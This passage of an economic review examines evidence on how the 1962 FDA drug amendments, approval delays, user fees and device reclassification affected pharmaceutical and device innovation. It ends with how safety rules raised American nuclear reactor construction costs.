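The economist Stanley Lebergott offered a third explanation, that after thalidomide doctors became warier of prescribing new drugs and companies of risking their reputations on them. He argued that introductions would have fallen even if the FDA had done nothing. Finally, Dr. Pettinga of the drug company Eli Lilly pointed out that advances in safety science had made tests for poisoning and birth defects more sophisticated and more expensive, and that companies would have run many of these tests anyway to avoid lawsuits and lost goodwill.

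These explanations are compatible, and some researchers accepted more than one. *Innovation and Foreign Investment Behavior of the U.S. Pharmaceutical Industry* (Cohen, Katz and Beck, 1975), a preliminary study of 22 companies, concluded that the 1962 law had raised research costs and that firms had also used up knowledge accumulated over many years. If Lebergott and Pettinga were even partly right, the law added only the cost of the testing that companies would otherwise have skipped.

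### Baily's regression and how it broke down

The economist Martin Baily published the first statistical estimate in 1972. He used American data for 1954 to 1969 and tried to measure regulation and depletion together. His equation, as Grabowski and colleagues reproduce it, was

log(N/E) = 4.708 − 1.337D − 0.0385P

D stands for regulation and is 0 through 1961 and 1 from 1962 on. P stands for depletion and is a seven-year moving average of past drug introductions. Baily reasoned that the more drugs companies had already found, the fewer easy ones to find remained.

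The logarithm is a natural one, so the coefficient on D converts directly into a cost multiplier, the factor by which a rule raises the cost of one new product. When D goes from 0 to 1 and P stays the same, productivity is multiplied by e^−1.337, or about 0.26. Cost is the inverse of productivity, so it is multiplied by

e^1.337 ≈ 3.8

A table in Baily's own paper gives a lower figure, with the cost of producing a constant number of drugs rising by a factor of 2.35 in 1962. Grabowski and colleagues explain that the table combines the effects of regulation and depletion, whereas 3.8 is the effect of regulation with depletion held constant.

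Baily's equation explained 95% of the variation in productivity, and both of its effects were statistically significant. But he had only 16 years of data, and the result did not survive the next five. When Grabowski and colleagues extended the data to 1974, they got

log(N/E) = −0.88 − 2.26D − 0.003P

The depletion coefficient had shrunk by more than 90% and was no longer distinguishable from zero. The regulation coefficient had grown in magnitude to −2.26, which implies a cost multiplier of e^2.26, or about 9.6. Grabowski and colleagues took this instability as a sign that Baily's measure of depletion was poor, and did not offer the multiplier as an estimate of the law's effect. Other versions of the equation performed no better.

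The problem probably comes from how Baily constructed P. Companies introduced few drugs after 1962, and by the early 1970s those years were pulling down the moving average. By Baily's logic, research should then have been getting easier, but productivity kept falling, so the equation could fit the new data only if P had little effect. D then absorbed almost the whole difference between the 1950s and the later years, whatever had caused it.

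This result means that one measure of depletion failed, and it tells us little about whether depletion occurred. If companies had already made the easy discoveries, a few slow years would not make those discoveries available again. Critics of the FDA therefore cannot use the second equation to dismiss research depletion, and the agency's defenders cannot use the first to prove it.

### Britain as the control

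Grabowski and colleagues stopped trying to measure depletion directly and looked for an advanced country without the 1962 amendments to compare with the United States. They reasoned that scientific opportunities, advances in testing and fear of another thalidomide should affect drug companies in every advanced country.

The comparison country was Britain, where companies also invested heavily in research and doctors had similar training. Until 1963 the British government did little to control a drug's safety before it went on sale. It then set up a committee to review safety in advance, much as American law had required since 1938. But it did not require formal proof of effectiveness, or make advance approval of trial plans compulsory, until the Medicines Act took effect in 1971. So for most of the 1960s, British companies worked under something like the American rules from before 1962.

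The total number of new drugs introduced in Britain would have been a poor control, because American companies accounted for 38% to 47% of British prescription-drug sales. If the amendments held back drugs from American laboratories, Britain would get fewer of them too. This seems to have happened. In *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, Grabowski and Vernon (1977) found that the number of American discoveries introduced in Britain fell from 57 in 1960–62 to 24 in 1966–68. The comparison therefore counts only the drugs that came from laboratories in each country, whoever owned them.

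| Period | United States: NCEs per $1 million of research (1963 dollars) | Britain: NCEs per $1 million of research (1963 dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, productivity fell by a factor of 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If American productivity would have fallen as much as Britain's without the 1962 amendments, the amendments account for the remaining factor of about 2.1 (5.9/2.8).

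The research cost of an American new chemical entity (NCE) rose from $4.3 million to about $26 million. If it had followed the British trend, it would have reached about $12 million. All these dollar figures are too high, because they count all research spending as spending on NCEs, when the true share may have been about half. This does not affect the multiplier as long as that share did not change much.

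Grabowski and colleagues then refined the comparison with a regression. British productivity had declined by about 15% a year from 1960 to 1970. They assumed that American productivity would have declined at the same rate after 1960 without the amendments, and estimated how much further it dropped:

log(N/E) = −0.49 − 0.85D − 0.10T₁ − 0.15T₂

T₁ counts the years up to 1960 and T₂ the years after. The computer estimated every number except the last, which came from Britain. The coefficient on D gives a cost multiplier of

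e^0.85 ≈ 2.3

They tried several variations. In one, they measured the FDA's strictness by its average approval time, which rose from 7 months to 27, instead of treating the change as a sudden step in 1962. In another, they allowed for the growing delay between research spending and a drug's launch, which they estimated at 2.5 years in the mid-1950s and 8 years by 1970.

| How the equation measures regulation | Multiplier with a fixed five-year research lag | Multiplier with a growing research lag |
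|---|---|---|
| Sudden step in 1962 | 2.36 | 2.16 |
| FDA approval time | 1.86 | 1.83 |

This is where their range of 1.8 to 2.3 comes from. They concluded that the amendments "probably, at a minimum, doubled" the cost of a new drug, which goes slightly beyond the range because its low end is below 2. They justified this by arguing that the method was more likely to understate the effect than to overstate it.

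They also say that regulation accounted for more than a third of the cost increase. This share is easy to misread because regulation and worldwide trends multiply each other's effects. If a drug costs 1 unit at first, worldwide trends triple the cost and the law doubles it, the total is 6. Without the law the cost would have been 3, so repealing it would remove 3 of the 5 added units, or 60%. But the law by itself would have raised the cost only from 1 to 2, which is 20% of the increase. Dividing the increase in proportion to the logarithms of the two multipliers gives the law 39%. *Pharmaceutical R&D* (1993), a report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), puts regulation's share at about half, using the same study. The law's multiplier is a better number to quote because it does not depend on how the increase is divided.

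### Reasons the estimate could be too low or too high

Grabowski and colleagues knew that Britain was an imperfect control. Britain tightened its own safety rules in 1963, and British exporters had to meet American standards, both of which would have raised research costs there too. The study still subtracts the whole British decline, so it tends to understate the cost of the amendments.

A test for a shift in British productivity in 1963 found no statistically significant change, but this is weak evidence that none occurred. The central estimate was a coefficient of −0.35, which would mean a cost increase of about 40%, and with only 11 years of data the test could easily miss a real effect of that size.

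The British trend may also be too steep for the United States. Estimating the decline after 1960 from the American data gives about 9% a year instead of 15%. A slower background decline would mean that more of the total American decline was attributable to the law.

Other features of the study push the estimate up. The regulation variable switches on at the start of 1962, but Congress did not pass the amendments until October. Introductions had already fallen steeply from their 1959 peak by then, and the equation counts the low number for 1962 as an effect of a law that did not exist for most of the year. Baily's equation has the same flaw. With so few years of data, treating 1962 as a pre-amendment year could change the results considerably.

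The count of American drugs also leaves out some successful research, because it included a drug discovered in an American laboratory only once it went on sale in the United States. Grabowski and Vernon found that of the 28 American discoveries introduced in Britain in 1972–74, 6 reached the United States later and 12 had not reached it at all. The productivity figures included the money companies had spent on these drugs but not the drugs themselves. This was still a loss for American patients, but faster approval might have fixed it without making research any cheaper, so it is misleading to treat the whole loss as a higher cost of development.

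The choice of end date matters even more. If the comparison runs to 1970–74 instead of 1966–70, productivity falls by a factor of 8 in the United States and 6.7 in Britain, which leaves a multiplier of only 1.2. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that the Medicines Act explains why Britain's decline caught up, so they confined the British trend to the years before 1971. If they are right, the late British fall is further evidence that requiring proof of effectiveness is expensive. But it could also mean that both countries were running out of easy discoveries and the United States ran out first. By then the industry had also begun moving research across borders, which makes it harder to treat the two countries as separate cases.

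A doubling of cost is a reasonable central estimate, though the evidence does not support much more precision than that. Peltzman also estimated a doubling, by extending the pre-1962 trend in American research costs forward. He did not use British data, but his study and the one that did share much of the same American data and could share its faults. Multipliers of 3.8 or more rest on a measure of depletion that failed.

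Industry-funded work from 1981 covered only a set of FDA regulations that the drug manufacturers' trade association and nine of its members had selected as unnecessary. According to OTA, the economist Ronald Hansen estimated that these rules reduced R&D productivity by 20–30%, which is equivalent to multiplying the cost of each new drug by 1.25 to 1.4. Because the companies chose the rules, the result reflects how much they thought they could save, and it doesn't measure what patients would have lost without the rules.

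### Wiggins on what happened in 1962 and afterwards

Industry-wide data have a further weakness, because a single total can hide large differences between kinds of drugs. It is easier to prove that an antibiotic works than that a heart drug does, for example, so the efficacy requirement should have burdened some kinds of drugs more than others. Steven Wiggins used this variation in his doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, *Product quality regulation and innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (1979). He divided drugs into therapeutic classes, which are groups that treat similar conditions.

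He estimated two equations with data from the 1970s. The first related new drugs to research spending and measured how far regulation reduced the return on each dollar. The second measured how far regulation discouraged companies from spending on research. Combining them gave the total effect, which none of the earlier cost multipliers could measure.

According to OTA's summary of Wiggins's 1981 study, the 1962 law reduced new drug introductions by about 60%, but not until the 1970s. Part of the loss came directly from the new requirements and part from companies dropping projects they no longer expected to be profitable.

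In his thesis, Wiggins had also broken down the fall of the early 1960s by therapeutic class, and he concluded that the results gave "strong support" to the view that factors other than regulation had started it. This finding and the 60% loss concern different periods, so they need not conflict. Other factors may have started the decline, and regulation, as it became stricter over the following decade, may have prevented a recovery.

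If that is what happened, studies that date the effect of regulation to 1962 are partly measuring something else. In the Grabowski study, the version with a sudden step fits the data slightly better than the version in which approval times lengthen gradually. Grabowski and colleagues suggest that this is because failures during clinical trials, which approval times do not capture, had a more immediate effect. Wiggins's work suggests instead that the step fits well because it picks up a drop that had other causes. The gradual version, with its multiplier of about 1.8, would then be the better guide to regulation's effect.

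Wiggins's findings complicate both sides' arguments. Peltzman attributed the entire fall after 1962 to the amendments, which is hard to defend if other factors started it. The FDA's defenders emphasised that the decline began before the law, but the amendments could still have had a large effect ten years later.

### Small firms and large ones

The estimate that the amendments roughly doubled the cost of each new drug is an average, and the burden may have varied greatly between companies. A large trial costs about the same whoever runs it, and a company with many products can survive a failure that would ruin a smaller one.

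Grabowski and Vernon counted the companies that introduced at least one new chemical entity. There were 51 in 1957–61, 34 in 1962–66 and 23 in 1967–71. Some of this decline is to be expected, because the number of new drugs fell from 233 in the first period to 76 in the last. The rise in the share of innovation from the four companies with the highest drug sales is more telling. Measured by the early sales of new drugs, their share was about a quarter in the first two periods and 49% in 1967–71, while their share of the industry's total sales stayed at about a quarter. With so few new drugs, a few bestsellers could have produced much of that increase. Still, the timing fits Wiggins's finding that regulation had its main effect some years after 1962.

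Large companies could also work around the rules by testing a compound abroad and repeating the trials in the United States only if it looked promising. Fifteen large firms did virtually all their first human tests at home before 1966, but by 1974 they did about half of them in other countries. Large companies could also sell drugs abroad while waiting for American approval. Because American law prohibited exports of unapproved drugs, this required a foreign factory or a foreign partner to license the drug to. A small domestic firm could rarely manage to have a factory abroad, and licensing meant giving up part of the profit.

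Lacy Glenn Thomas, one of the three economists behind the British comparison, later repeated it for firms of different sizes in *Regulation and Firm Size* (1990). Thomas found that FDA regulation had caused "devastating reductions in research productivity" at smaller American companies. Innovation at larger companies mostly followed the same path as in Britain, according to OTA, while sales of their new drugs rose substantially. Thomas concluded that the largest firms had apparently benefited from regulation because they faced less competition.

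If large firms did about as well as British ones, their cost multiplier was close to 1, and the multiplier for small firms must have been well above 2 to produce the average. The amendments would then have slowed innovation mainly by driving out smaller innovators, and a subsidy or simpler procedure for those firms might have recovered much of the loss. Peter Temin, an economic historian who supervised Wiggins's thesis, found a less clear pattern in the 1950s and 1960s. He reasoned that if regulation had kept competitors out, the industry should have ended up with fewer, larger and more profitable firms. Companies did grow, but he found little consolidation or increase in profits, and he gave more weight to technological opportunity and weak patent protection than to regulation.

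More recent evidence comes from medical devices, where the FDA has loosened its rules for some types and not others. This allows a better comparison than one country before and after one law. Rogers (2023), in *Regulating the Innovators*, found that deregulation increased both the number and the quality of new technologies in the affected types, with particularly large gains among small and inexperienced firms. Devices differ from drugs, and removing a rule may not simply reverse the effect of imposing it. But the result supports Thomas's finding that regulation burdens small firms most.

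### From a cost multiplier to a number of missing drugs

The number of drugs lost depends on research spending as well as the cost of each drug. If spending had stayed fixed, a 2.3-fold increase in cost per drug would have cut output to 1/2.3, or 43% of its earlier level, so the law would have eliminated 57% of new drugs.

Companies decide for themselves how much to spend on drug development. When each drug costs more to develop, they drop the projects that are no longer worthwhile but spend more on the ones they continue, so their total spending can rise or fall.

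A simple formula covers both possibilities. Suppose that each 1% rise in the cost of a drug reduces the number of new drugs by about e%. A cost multiplier of m then changes output by a factor of m^−e and total research spending by a factor of m^(1−e). For m = 2.3:

| Value of e | Research spending | New drugs |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | rises 52% | fall 34% |
| 1 | stays the same | fall 57% |
| 2 | falls 57% | fall 81% |

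Research spending rose severalfold while drug introductions declined, but it might have grown faster without the law. Falling returns suggest that it would have. Grabowski and colleagues cite David Schwartzman's estimate that the pre-tax return on drug research fell from 22.8% in the early 1960s to 6.6% for drugs introduced between 1966 and 1972. They inferred that companies had not yet made many of the cuts that such poor returns would justify.

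Those cuts do not seem to have lasted, if they happened at all. *A New Look at the Returns and Risks to Pharmaceutical R&D*, a later study, examined 100 drugs from the 1970s and accounted for the higher drug prices of the 1980s. It found that the average drug earned about the industry's 9% cost of capital. Drugs from the second half of the 1970s earned markedly more, which fits the faster growth in research spending. Companies evidently adjust their research budgets to expected profits, so an estimate of the law's effect on output has to include that adjustment.

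Grabowski and colleagues tried to estimate the response of research spending directly, but their results, though mostly in the expected direction, were often not statistically significant because they were too imprecise. The other studies allow a rough estimate. OTA summarises Peltzman's results as half as many new drugs at twice the cost, which implies that e is 1 and that research spending did not change. Peltzman's broader count, which includes combination products, shows a loss of about 72% and implies that e is nearer 2. Wiggins's total loss of 60%, combined with a cost multiplier between 1.8 and 2.3, implies that e is between 1.1 and 1.6, although this combines two studies with different methods and periods. None of these values is below 1, so the amendments probably did not increase research spending, but it is less certain that they reduced it. If they did, the cost multiplier alone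 understates the loss of new drugs.

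## Approval delay and what later changes in review speed showed

Approval delays can discourage drug research even if they don't make it more expensive, because the patent keeps running while the company waits to sell. The delay may come from longer trials or from a longer agency review of their results. A drug may also go on sale later in the United States than abroad, either because of these delays or because the company applied elsewhere first.

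The FDA's average time to approve a new drug rose from about 7 months in 1962 to about 27 months after 1967, according to the series that Grabowski and colleagues used for their lower cost multiplier of about 1.8. The average did not fall in the following decade. Wardell's 1979 article *More Regulation or Better Therapies?* cites a finding by Congress's General Accounting Office that reviews were taking 34 months, although the law allowed six. The Office blamed practices at both the FDA and the drug companies.

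Wardell's research group collected data from the whole American drug industry and found that a successful drug in 1976 needed about six years of human testing and two and a half years of review. Even an instant review would have shortened the total time by less than a third.

The FDA could also delay testing. In 1969 the drug company Squibb wanted to test whether ordinary doses of aspirin prevented deaths among people who had already had a heart attack. By Wardell's account, an FDA reviewer kept asking for more animal studies, requested all the world's literature on aspirin, and blocked the trial until Squibb gave up. The National Institutes of Health began a $16 million study of the same question five years later. Wardell was a determined critic of the agency, and this is only his side. Figures on review times would not include a delay like this one, because Squibb never applied for approval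 to sell.

### How waiting lowers the return on research

American patents then lasted 17 years. Wardell reports that the average new chemical entity (NCE) approved in 1966 had 13.8 years of patent protection left, and the average one approved in 1977 had 8.9. Longer development and review accounted for most of the difference.

Suppose a drug earns $10 million a year from its launch until its patent expires, and nothing afterwards. If the company discounts future income at 10% a year and launches the drug d years into the patent, the income is worth

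V = (10 / 0.10) × (1.10^−d − 1.10^−17)

in millions of dollars at the start. A launch after four years makes the drug worth $48.5 million, and a launch after eight years makes it worth $26.9 million, or 45% less. If the research costs $30 million, the company would go ahead in the first case and drop the project in the second, although the research costs the same in both.

If a patent extension gave the company its four years back, the drug would be worth $33.1 million. That is enough to save this project, but it recovers less than a third of the loss because the company still has to wait longer for its money. Congress began restoring some patent time in 1984. In *Peltzman Revisited*, the economist Casey Mulligan (2021) uses an average of 11.5 years of effective protection, including these extensions.

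In *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (2015), Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams looked for this effect in cancer research. A trial that measures survival takes longer when patients live longer, so a drug for early-stage cancer takes more time to test than one for advanced cancer. They compared cancers by how long patients usually survive and found less research where survival was longer. Greater demand from dying patients or the difficulty of treating early cancers could also explain this pattern, but it was much weaker for blood cancers, where regulators had long accepted quicker measures than survival. This suggests that trial length was at least partly responsible.

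Quicker measures can leave patients not knowing whether a drug will help them live longer, a drawback the study was not designed to estimate. The FDA's accelerated approval pathway lets companies sell some cancer drugs on early evidence, such as shrinking tumours. According to ecancer's *Accelerated cancer drug approvals deliver limited survival gains at high cost* (2025), 178,000 patients in Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people, got early access to drugs this way between 2012 and 2020. Later research showed that fewer than half of the drugs helped people live longer, though the others may have had other benefits.

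### Measuring the drug lag against Britain

The best-known evidence of late launches comes from *Regulation and Drug Development*, a mid-1970s book by Wardell and Lasagna. They listed the 180 new drugs introduced in Britain or the United States from 1962 to 1971 in nine areas of medicine. By the end of 1971, 82 were on sale in both countries, and 14 of these had reached both in the same year.

| | Britain | United States |
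|---|---|---|
| Drugs sold in both countries that arrived here first | 43 | 25 |
| Average lead | 2.8 years | 2.4 years |
| Drugs sold only here | 77 | 21 |
| Average time on sale by the end of 1971 | 3.3 years | 3.2 years |

Wardell and Lasagna also measured earlier access in "drug-years", the number of drugs multiplied by the years of earlier access. For drugs sold in both countries, Britain had 120 drug-years and the United States 59. The difference averages only about nine months per drug across all 82 drugs. Most of the drug lag therefore came from the 77 drugs that Americans could not buy. Some of those reached the United States after the study ended in 1971. The asthma drug cromolyn sodium, for example, arrived in 1973, five and a half years after it reached Britain.

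Counting launches gives a near-copy of an old drug the same weight as a breakthrough. It also ignores which uses the regulator has approved. Propranolol counts as available in the United States from the 1960s, but the FDA did not approve it for angina until 1973 and still had not approved it for high blood pressure in 1975. The records of launch dates also had gaps because one of the main sources covered pharmacies but not hospitals.

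It is also hard to say how much of the lag American rules caused. The count begins in 1962, so there is no earlier period for comparison, and British companies might have launched at home first under any rules. Wardell partly answers the second point with two drugs that American firms developed. The United States was the fifteenth country to get the anti-inflammatory drug indomethacin and the fortieth to get the tuberculosis drug capreomycin.

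Wardell's group later extended the count to March 1979 and got similar ratios. Britain had three to four times as many exclusive drugs as the United States, and about twice as many of the shared drugs had reached Britain first. Because the new count included the 1960s, it would have hidden much of any recent improvement. Wardell noted that American access to blood-pressure drugs had moved closer to world trends since the FDA reorganised its heart-drug division.

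The order of more recent drug launches reflects more than how strict each regulator is. Researchers at Brown University School of Public Health (2026) found that companies typically submit drugs with little advantage over existing treatments to the FDA months or even years before they apply in other rich countries. The researchers attribute this to a mix of business incentives and policy choices. Launch order is therefore a poor measure of regulation alone, since a country can get drugs early because they sell well there.

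Wardell and Lasagna found little sign that the lag had protected Americans from toxic drugs, as the FDA argued. Among the drugs sold only in Britain, they identified two that later proved toxic enough to be withdrawn or restricted, plus a disinfectant that burned babies' skin when companies put it to a new use. They also cite a study of more than 6,000 hospital patients in which treatment caused 27 deaths, only two of them involving new or recent drugs. Because doctors prescribe old drugs far more often, this is weak evidence about the risk to a patient who takes a new one.

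Cautious regulation is meant to prevent rare disasters, so a decade without one is also too short to show its value. Long delays can be disastrous too. Peltzman estimated that a two-year delay in the first effective tuberculosis drugs would have killed about 13,000 Americans.

### What user fees did to review times and safety

In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees in return for meeting review deadlines. The agency used the money to hire reviewers and committed to deciding most applications within six to ten months. The law did not change the standard of proof, so it comes closer than most reforms to testing the effect of review speed alone.

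In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated how much sooner the law had brought drugs to market and what the extra time on sale was worth to companies and patients. They put the gain at $7–11 billion for companies and $7–20 billion for patients. At $100,000 for a year of life, the total of $14–31 billion is equivalent to 140,000–310,000 years of life. They compared this with the harm from drugs that the FDA approved under the law and later withdrew, which came to at most about 56,000 years of life even if the law was blamed for all of it. Mulligan cites the study as showing a clear gain with minimal loss of safety.

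The estimate of harm is the weak part because it relied on reports that patients, doctors and companies send to the FDA, which miss many cases. For the painkiller Vioxx, on sale from 1999 to 2004, the reports implied 1,349 deaths. David Graham and colleagues (2005) compared patients of a large Californian health insurer who took different painkillers, and estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 cases of serious heart disease across the country. If 44% were fatal, as they assumed, the drug killed between 39,000 and 62,000 people. Philipson and colleagues counted 16 years of life lost per death. At that rate, even the lower number comes to more than 600,000 years, about twice their highest estimate of the law's benefits.

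A slower FDA might also have approved Vioxx, so not all of these deaths can be attributed to the user fees. If the fees brought the drug to market a year earlier, they caused roughly a fifth of the harm, or 125,000–200,000 lost years of life. That range overlaps with the estimated benefits, so whether the law did more good than harm could depend on this one drug.

The study's evidence on innovation is also indirect. Philipson and colleagues calculated the higher profits from earlier sales, which should encourage companies to develop more drugs, but they did not measure whether companies developed more.

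### Medical devices moved to lighter rules

Rogers counted new medical devices, which the FDA sorts into three classes by risk. The agency sometimes moves a whole type of device, such as soft contact lenses, to a lower class. A Class III device usually needs clinical evidence before approval, at an average cost of $75 million, according to a survey of mostly young companies. For a Class II device, the company generally has to show only that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which costs about $24 million. Most Class I devices need little more than registration of the factory.

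Rogers looked at device types that the FDA moved, before and after the move, and compared them with similar types that it had not moved or had not yet moved. The two groups had followed similar trends before the change.

The FDA moved twelve types of medical device from Class III to Class II on its own initiative. Patents and new devices then rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the measure and the comparison group. Applications jumped at once, partly because companies already had products waiting or on sale in Europe. Patents rose gradually over several years, which suggests that companies were also doing new research. The number of companies entering for the first time rose by 600%, though from a very low base of about one per device type each decade.

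These results allow a rough check on e, the percentage fall in new products for each 1% rise in their cost. The move to Class II cut approval costs by a factor of about 3, and new products rose by a factor of 2.4 to 4.4. If approval made up most of the cost of a new device, e would be between 0.8 and 1.3, close to the values the drug studies imply. But lighter review also shortens delays, which must explain part of the rise in new products, and the study cannot separate this effect from that of lower costs.

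After devices moved from Class III to Class II, Rogers found no consistent change in deaths or injuries, although the preferred comparison pointed to more hospitalisations. After moves from Class II to Class I, hospitalisations fell by 61–71%. The likely reason is that, after deregulation, companies could no longer defend themselves in court by showing that they had complied with the FDA's rules. Large companies, which had the most to lose in a lawsuit, improved safety the most. When the FDA deregulated another group of devices in 2015, their makers had no such defence to lose, and safety did not change.

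Legal liability seems to have partly replaced prior review, but only for familiar products. The FDA reclassified device types that it already considered relatively safe. Rogers estimates that moving a device type from Class III to Class II makes injuries more severe unless the type has been in use for at least about 30 years. The study therefore supports relaxing the rules for mature products much more than for new ones.

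### Mulligan's return to Peltzman's question

Peltzman had to guess the value of drugs that never appeared. Mulligan avoided this problem by studying generics, which are copies of drugs whose patents have expired. Doctors already know whether these drugs work, so delaying a copy does little to protect patients. Mulligan's study does not re-estimate the effect of the 1962 amendments. The University of Chicago's Initiative on Enabling Choice and Competition in Healthcare supported the research.

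Generics also show that user fees do not guarantee faster reviews. Congress introduced fees for generic applications in 2012, and the median approval time then rose from 32 months to 42 by 2015. Mulligan suggests that the 1992 fees worked better because companies, patients and the FDA all gained from them, whereas a new generic takes sales from existing manufacturers. Approvals began to rise in 2017, when a new commissioner, Scott Gottlieb, made competition a priority and Congress told the agency to favour drugs with few manufacturers. The monthly total went from 54 to 73, then fell to 61 after Gottlieb left.

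Faster approval of generics should reduce research, because the inventor loses more of its sales when the patent expires. Mulligan uses a model to weigh the lost research against the benefit of lower prices. In the model, the first generic increases competition the most, but the cost of getting it approved uses up most of the benefit, and the lost research outweighs the rest. Second and later generics bring a net benefit. From 2012 to 2020, the net gain equaled about 1% of a drug's revenue under patent. Mulligan puts Peltzman's estimate of the loss from the 1962 amendments at about 8% of industry revenue.

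This conclusion depends on how strongly research responds to profit. Mulligan assumed that patents were already the right length, which implies that a 10% rise in an inventor's profit produces only 0.6–0.8% more new drugs. By the paper's figures, the net gain disappears if the response is about three times as strong. The drug and device studies suggest that a 10% change in costs changes the number of new products by roughly 10%. If companies respond nearly as strongly to profit, faster approval of generics could do more harm than good.

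Mulligan's other case is the COVID-19 vaccines, where accelerated approval in 2020 benefited health and the whole economy. He adds that people waiting for an approved treatment may turn to untested remedies outside the FDA's control, so a delay can increase the use of unsafe products. Both effects are probably strongest in a pandemic, so the vaccines are a poor guide to the harm done by delaying an ordinary drug.

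### The trillions in the 2026 estimate

In June 2026, Philipson (2026) gave far larger estimates in *The FDA's New Leaders Can Unleash Innovation*. He wrote that cutting a year from the approval process would create about $10 trillion in economic value, and that cutting one to six years would create $10–49 trillion. The figures come from *The Multi-Trillion Dollar Opportunity in Reforming the FDA*, a report he co-wrote. The columnist David Hogberg (2026), in *The Trump Administration's Best Healthcare Idea Isn't the One Getting Attention*, gives the report's range as $4–61 trillion.

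Most of the $10 trillion comes from assuming, as Philipson argues, that medical products are worth about 15 times what buyers pay for them. American sales of drugs, biologics and devices were about $676 billion in 2024, and 15 times that is $10.1 trillion. Six years at the same rate would be $61 trillion, the top of the range that Hogberg reports.

The $10.1 trillion is the value of all the medical products Americans use in a year, including insulin and old antibiotics. Faster FDA review would bring forward only products not yet on sale, and the benefits would build up slowly as these replaced older ones. If the value of medical products grows by 5% a year, for example, having next year's products today is worth 5% of $10.1 trillion, or about $500 billion a year. Such gains would take decades to add up to $10 trillion, and later gains are worth less today.

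Philipson's multiple of 15 is also about 50 times Peltzman's. Peltzman's figures for the new drugs of 1960–62 imply that patients gained about 28 cents of surplus for every dollar they spent. He compared each new drug with the older drugs in its category, while Philipson's multiple covers all medical products, including treatments that have no good substitute. Peltzman's approach would undervalue a breakthrough, but it suits the typical new drug better, because most patients waiting for one can take something else in the meantime.

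Philipson also assumes that the FDA can shorten tests of effectiveness without approving many more ineffective drugs. He points out that doctors already prescribe approved drugs for uses the agency has never reviewed. But the mixed record of accelerated approval for cancer drugs suggests that some of the drugs arriving sooner would be worth far less than 15 times their price.

Unleash Prosperity, a free-market group, announced the report in *Trump Can Win the Race To Cure Deadly Diseases* (2026). Philipson is a senior fellow of the group, and its advocacy affiliate published the report. The announcement does not name a separate funder. The group later credited his research with helping to launch a new policy that the FDA announced three weeks after the report came out.

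According to Hogberg, the FDA's 2026 programme to shorten drug development, Operation Trialblazer, requires less animal testing and one large late-stage trial instead of two. Wardell criticised the two-trial requirement in 1979, citing a drug that cut the death rate from a brain infection from 70% to under 30% in a single study. One trial is enough when the effect is that large, but a second helps rule out luck when the effect is modest. By the usual statistical standard, a useless drug has about a 1 in 40 chance of passing one trial and a 1 in 1,600 chance of passing two.

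## How much safety rules added to the cost of American reactors

Safety rules can reduce the number of nuclear plants built by raising construction costs. A utility will order a reactor only if it expects the electricity to compete with power from coal or gas. The nuclear engineer Jacopo Buongiorno writes on the MIT Climate Portal that the cost of nuclear electricity "is primarily the cost of the plant". The Energy Information Administration put construction at roughly 70% of the cost of nuclear electricity in the 1980s. At that share, if construction costs triple and nothing else changes, the electricity costs 0.3 + 3 × 0.7 = 2.4 times as much. Slow construction also adds interest charges.

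Researchers look at building time and at cost per kilowatt of capacity, which lets them compare reactors of different sizes. They have to check how each cost figure treats financing. Pielke's *Can America Build Nuclear Again?* puts the recent Vogtle reactors in Georgia at about $15,700 per kilowatt with all costs included, and cites a government estimate of $7,821 for a new large reactor before financing. Interest accounts for part of that gap. The Energy Information Administration calculated that the reported costs of two identical plants in the 1980s could differ by as much as $2 billion because states had different rules for recording financing charges.

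### From $700 to $3,100 per kilowatt

The agency's 1986 study covered 75 reactors that utilities began building between 1966 and 1977. The agency removed financing charges from each plant's accounts and converted each year's spending to 1982 prices. Including financing, plants started in 1966–67 cost about $700 per kilowatt, and those started in 1974–75 cost about $3,100. Of the $2,400 increase, about $1,800 was overnight cost (labour, materials and equipment). Financing and rising prices during construction made up the other $600. That amount was small partly because inflation exceeded interest rates in five of the years from 1971 to 1981. Delay would normally cost more.

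| Construction started | Overnight cost the utility expected (per kW, 1982 dollars) | Final overnight cost | Building time (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1966–67 | $298 | $623 | 91 |
| 1968–69 | $361 | $1,062 | 107 |
| 1970–71 | $404 | $1,407 | 132 |
| 1972–73 | $594 | $1,891 | 131 |
| 1974–75 | $615 | $2,346 | 132 |
| 1976–77 | $794 | $2,132 | 112 |

Utilities expected some of the increase. Their initial cost estimates doubled between the first group and the 1974–75 group, but final costs rose by a factor of 3.8, so their forecasts were getting worse. Building time does not explain all of the increase. Plants started in 1974–75 took no longer to build than those started in 1970–71 but cost two thirds more.

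The last two groups include eight plants that were only about 90% complete, for which the agency used the owners' estimates. The agency left out plants due to open after 1986, and utilities had cancelled others. The slowest and most expensive projects are therefore probably missing, so the true increase may have been larger.

### Using the calendar to measure regulation

The Energy Information Administration could not measure regulation directly, so it tried two stand-ins from earlier research, a weighted count of regulations and the nuclear industry's total capacity. Neither predicted costs better than the date construction began, which the agency ended up using. All three rose year after year, so their effects were very hard to separate in a statistical model.

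It then fitted an equation to 67 of the plants. With the smaller terms left out, and the date converted from days to years, it is

log(cost per kW) = constant + 0.088Y + 1.21 log(T) − 0.57 log(S)

Y is the year construction started, T is the building time and S is the reactor's size. The smaller terms include region, whether the reactor was the first on its site, and who managed construction. The full equation explains 83% of the variation in cost.

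The coefficient on Y means that a plant cost 9.2% more than an otherwise identical plant started a year earlier. Over eight years this compounds to a factor of about 2.0. The coefficient on T means that a plant that took 1% longer to build cost about 1.2% more. Average building time rose from 91 to 132 months between the first group and the 1974–75 group, which implies a further factor of

(132 / 91)^1.21 ≈ 1.6

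Together the two effects multiply the cost by about 3.2, which is most of the 3.8-fold increase.

The factor of 2.0 combines the effect of the rules in force when construction began with the effect of everything else that changed steadily over those years, such as builders' growing experience. Productivity was also falling across the construction industry, which would have raised costs under any rules. The steady yearly trend behind the factor also treats all years alike, whereas Montgomery and Quirk, in *Cost Escalation in Nuclear Power*, relate the cost increases before 1970 to supply bottlenecks and the later ones to changes in licensing and stricter safety standards.

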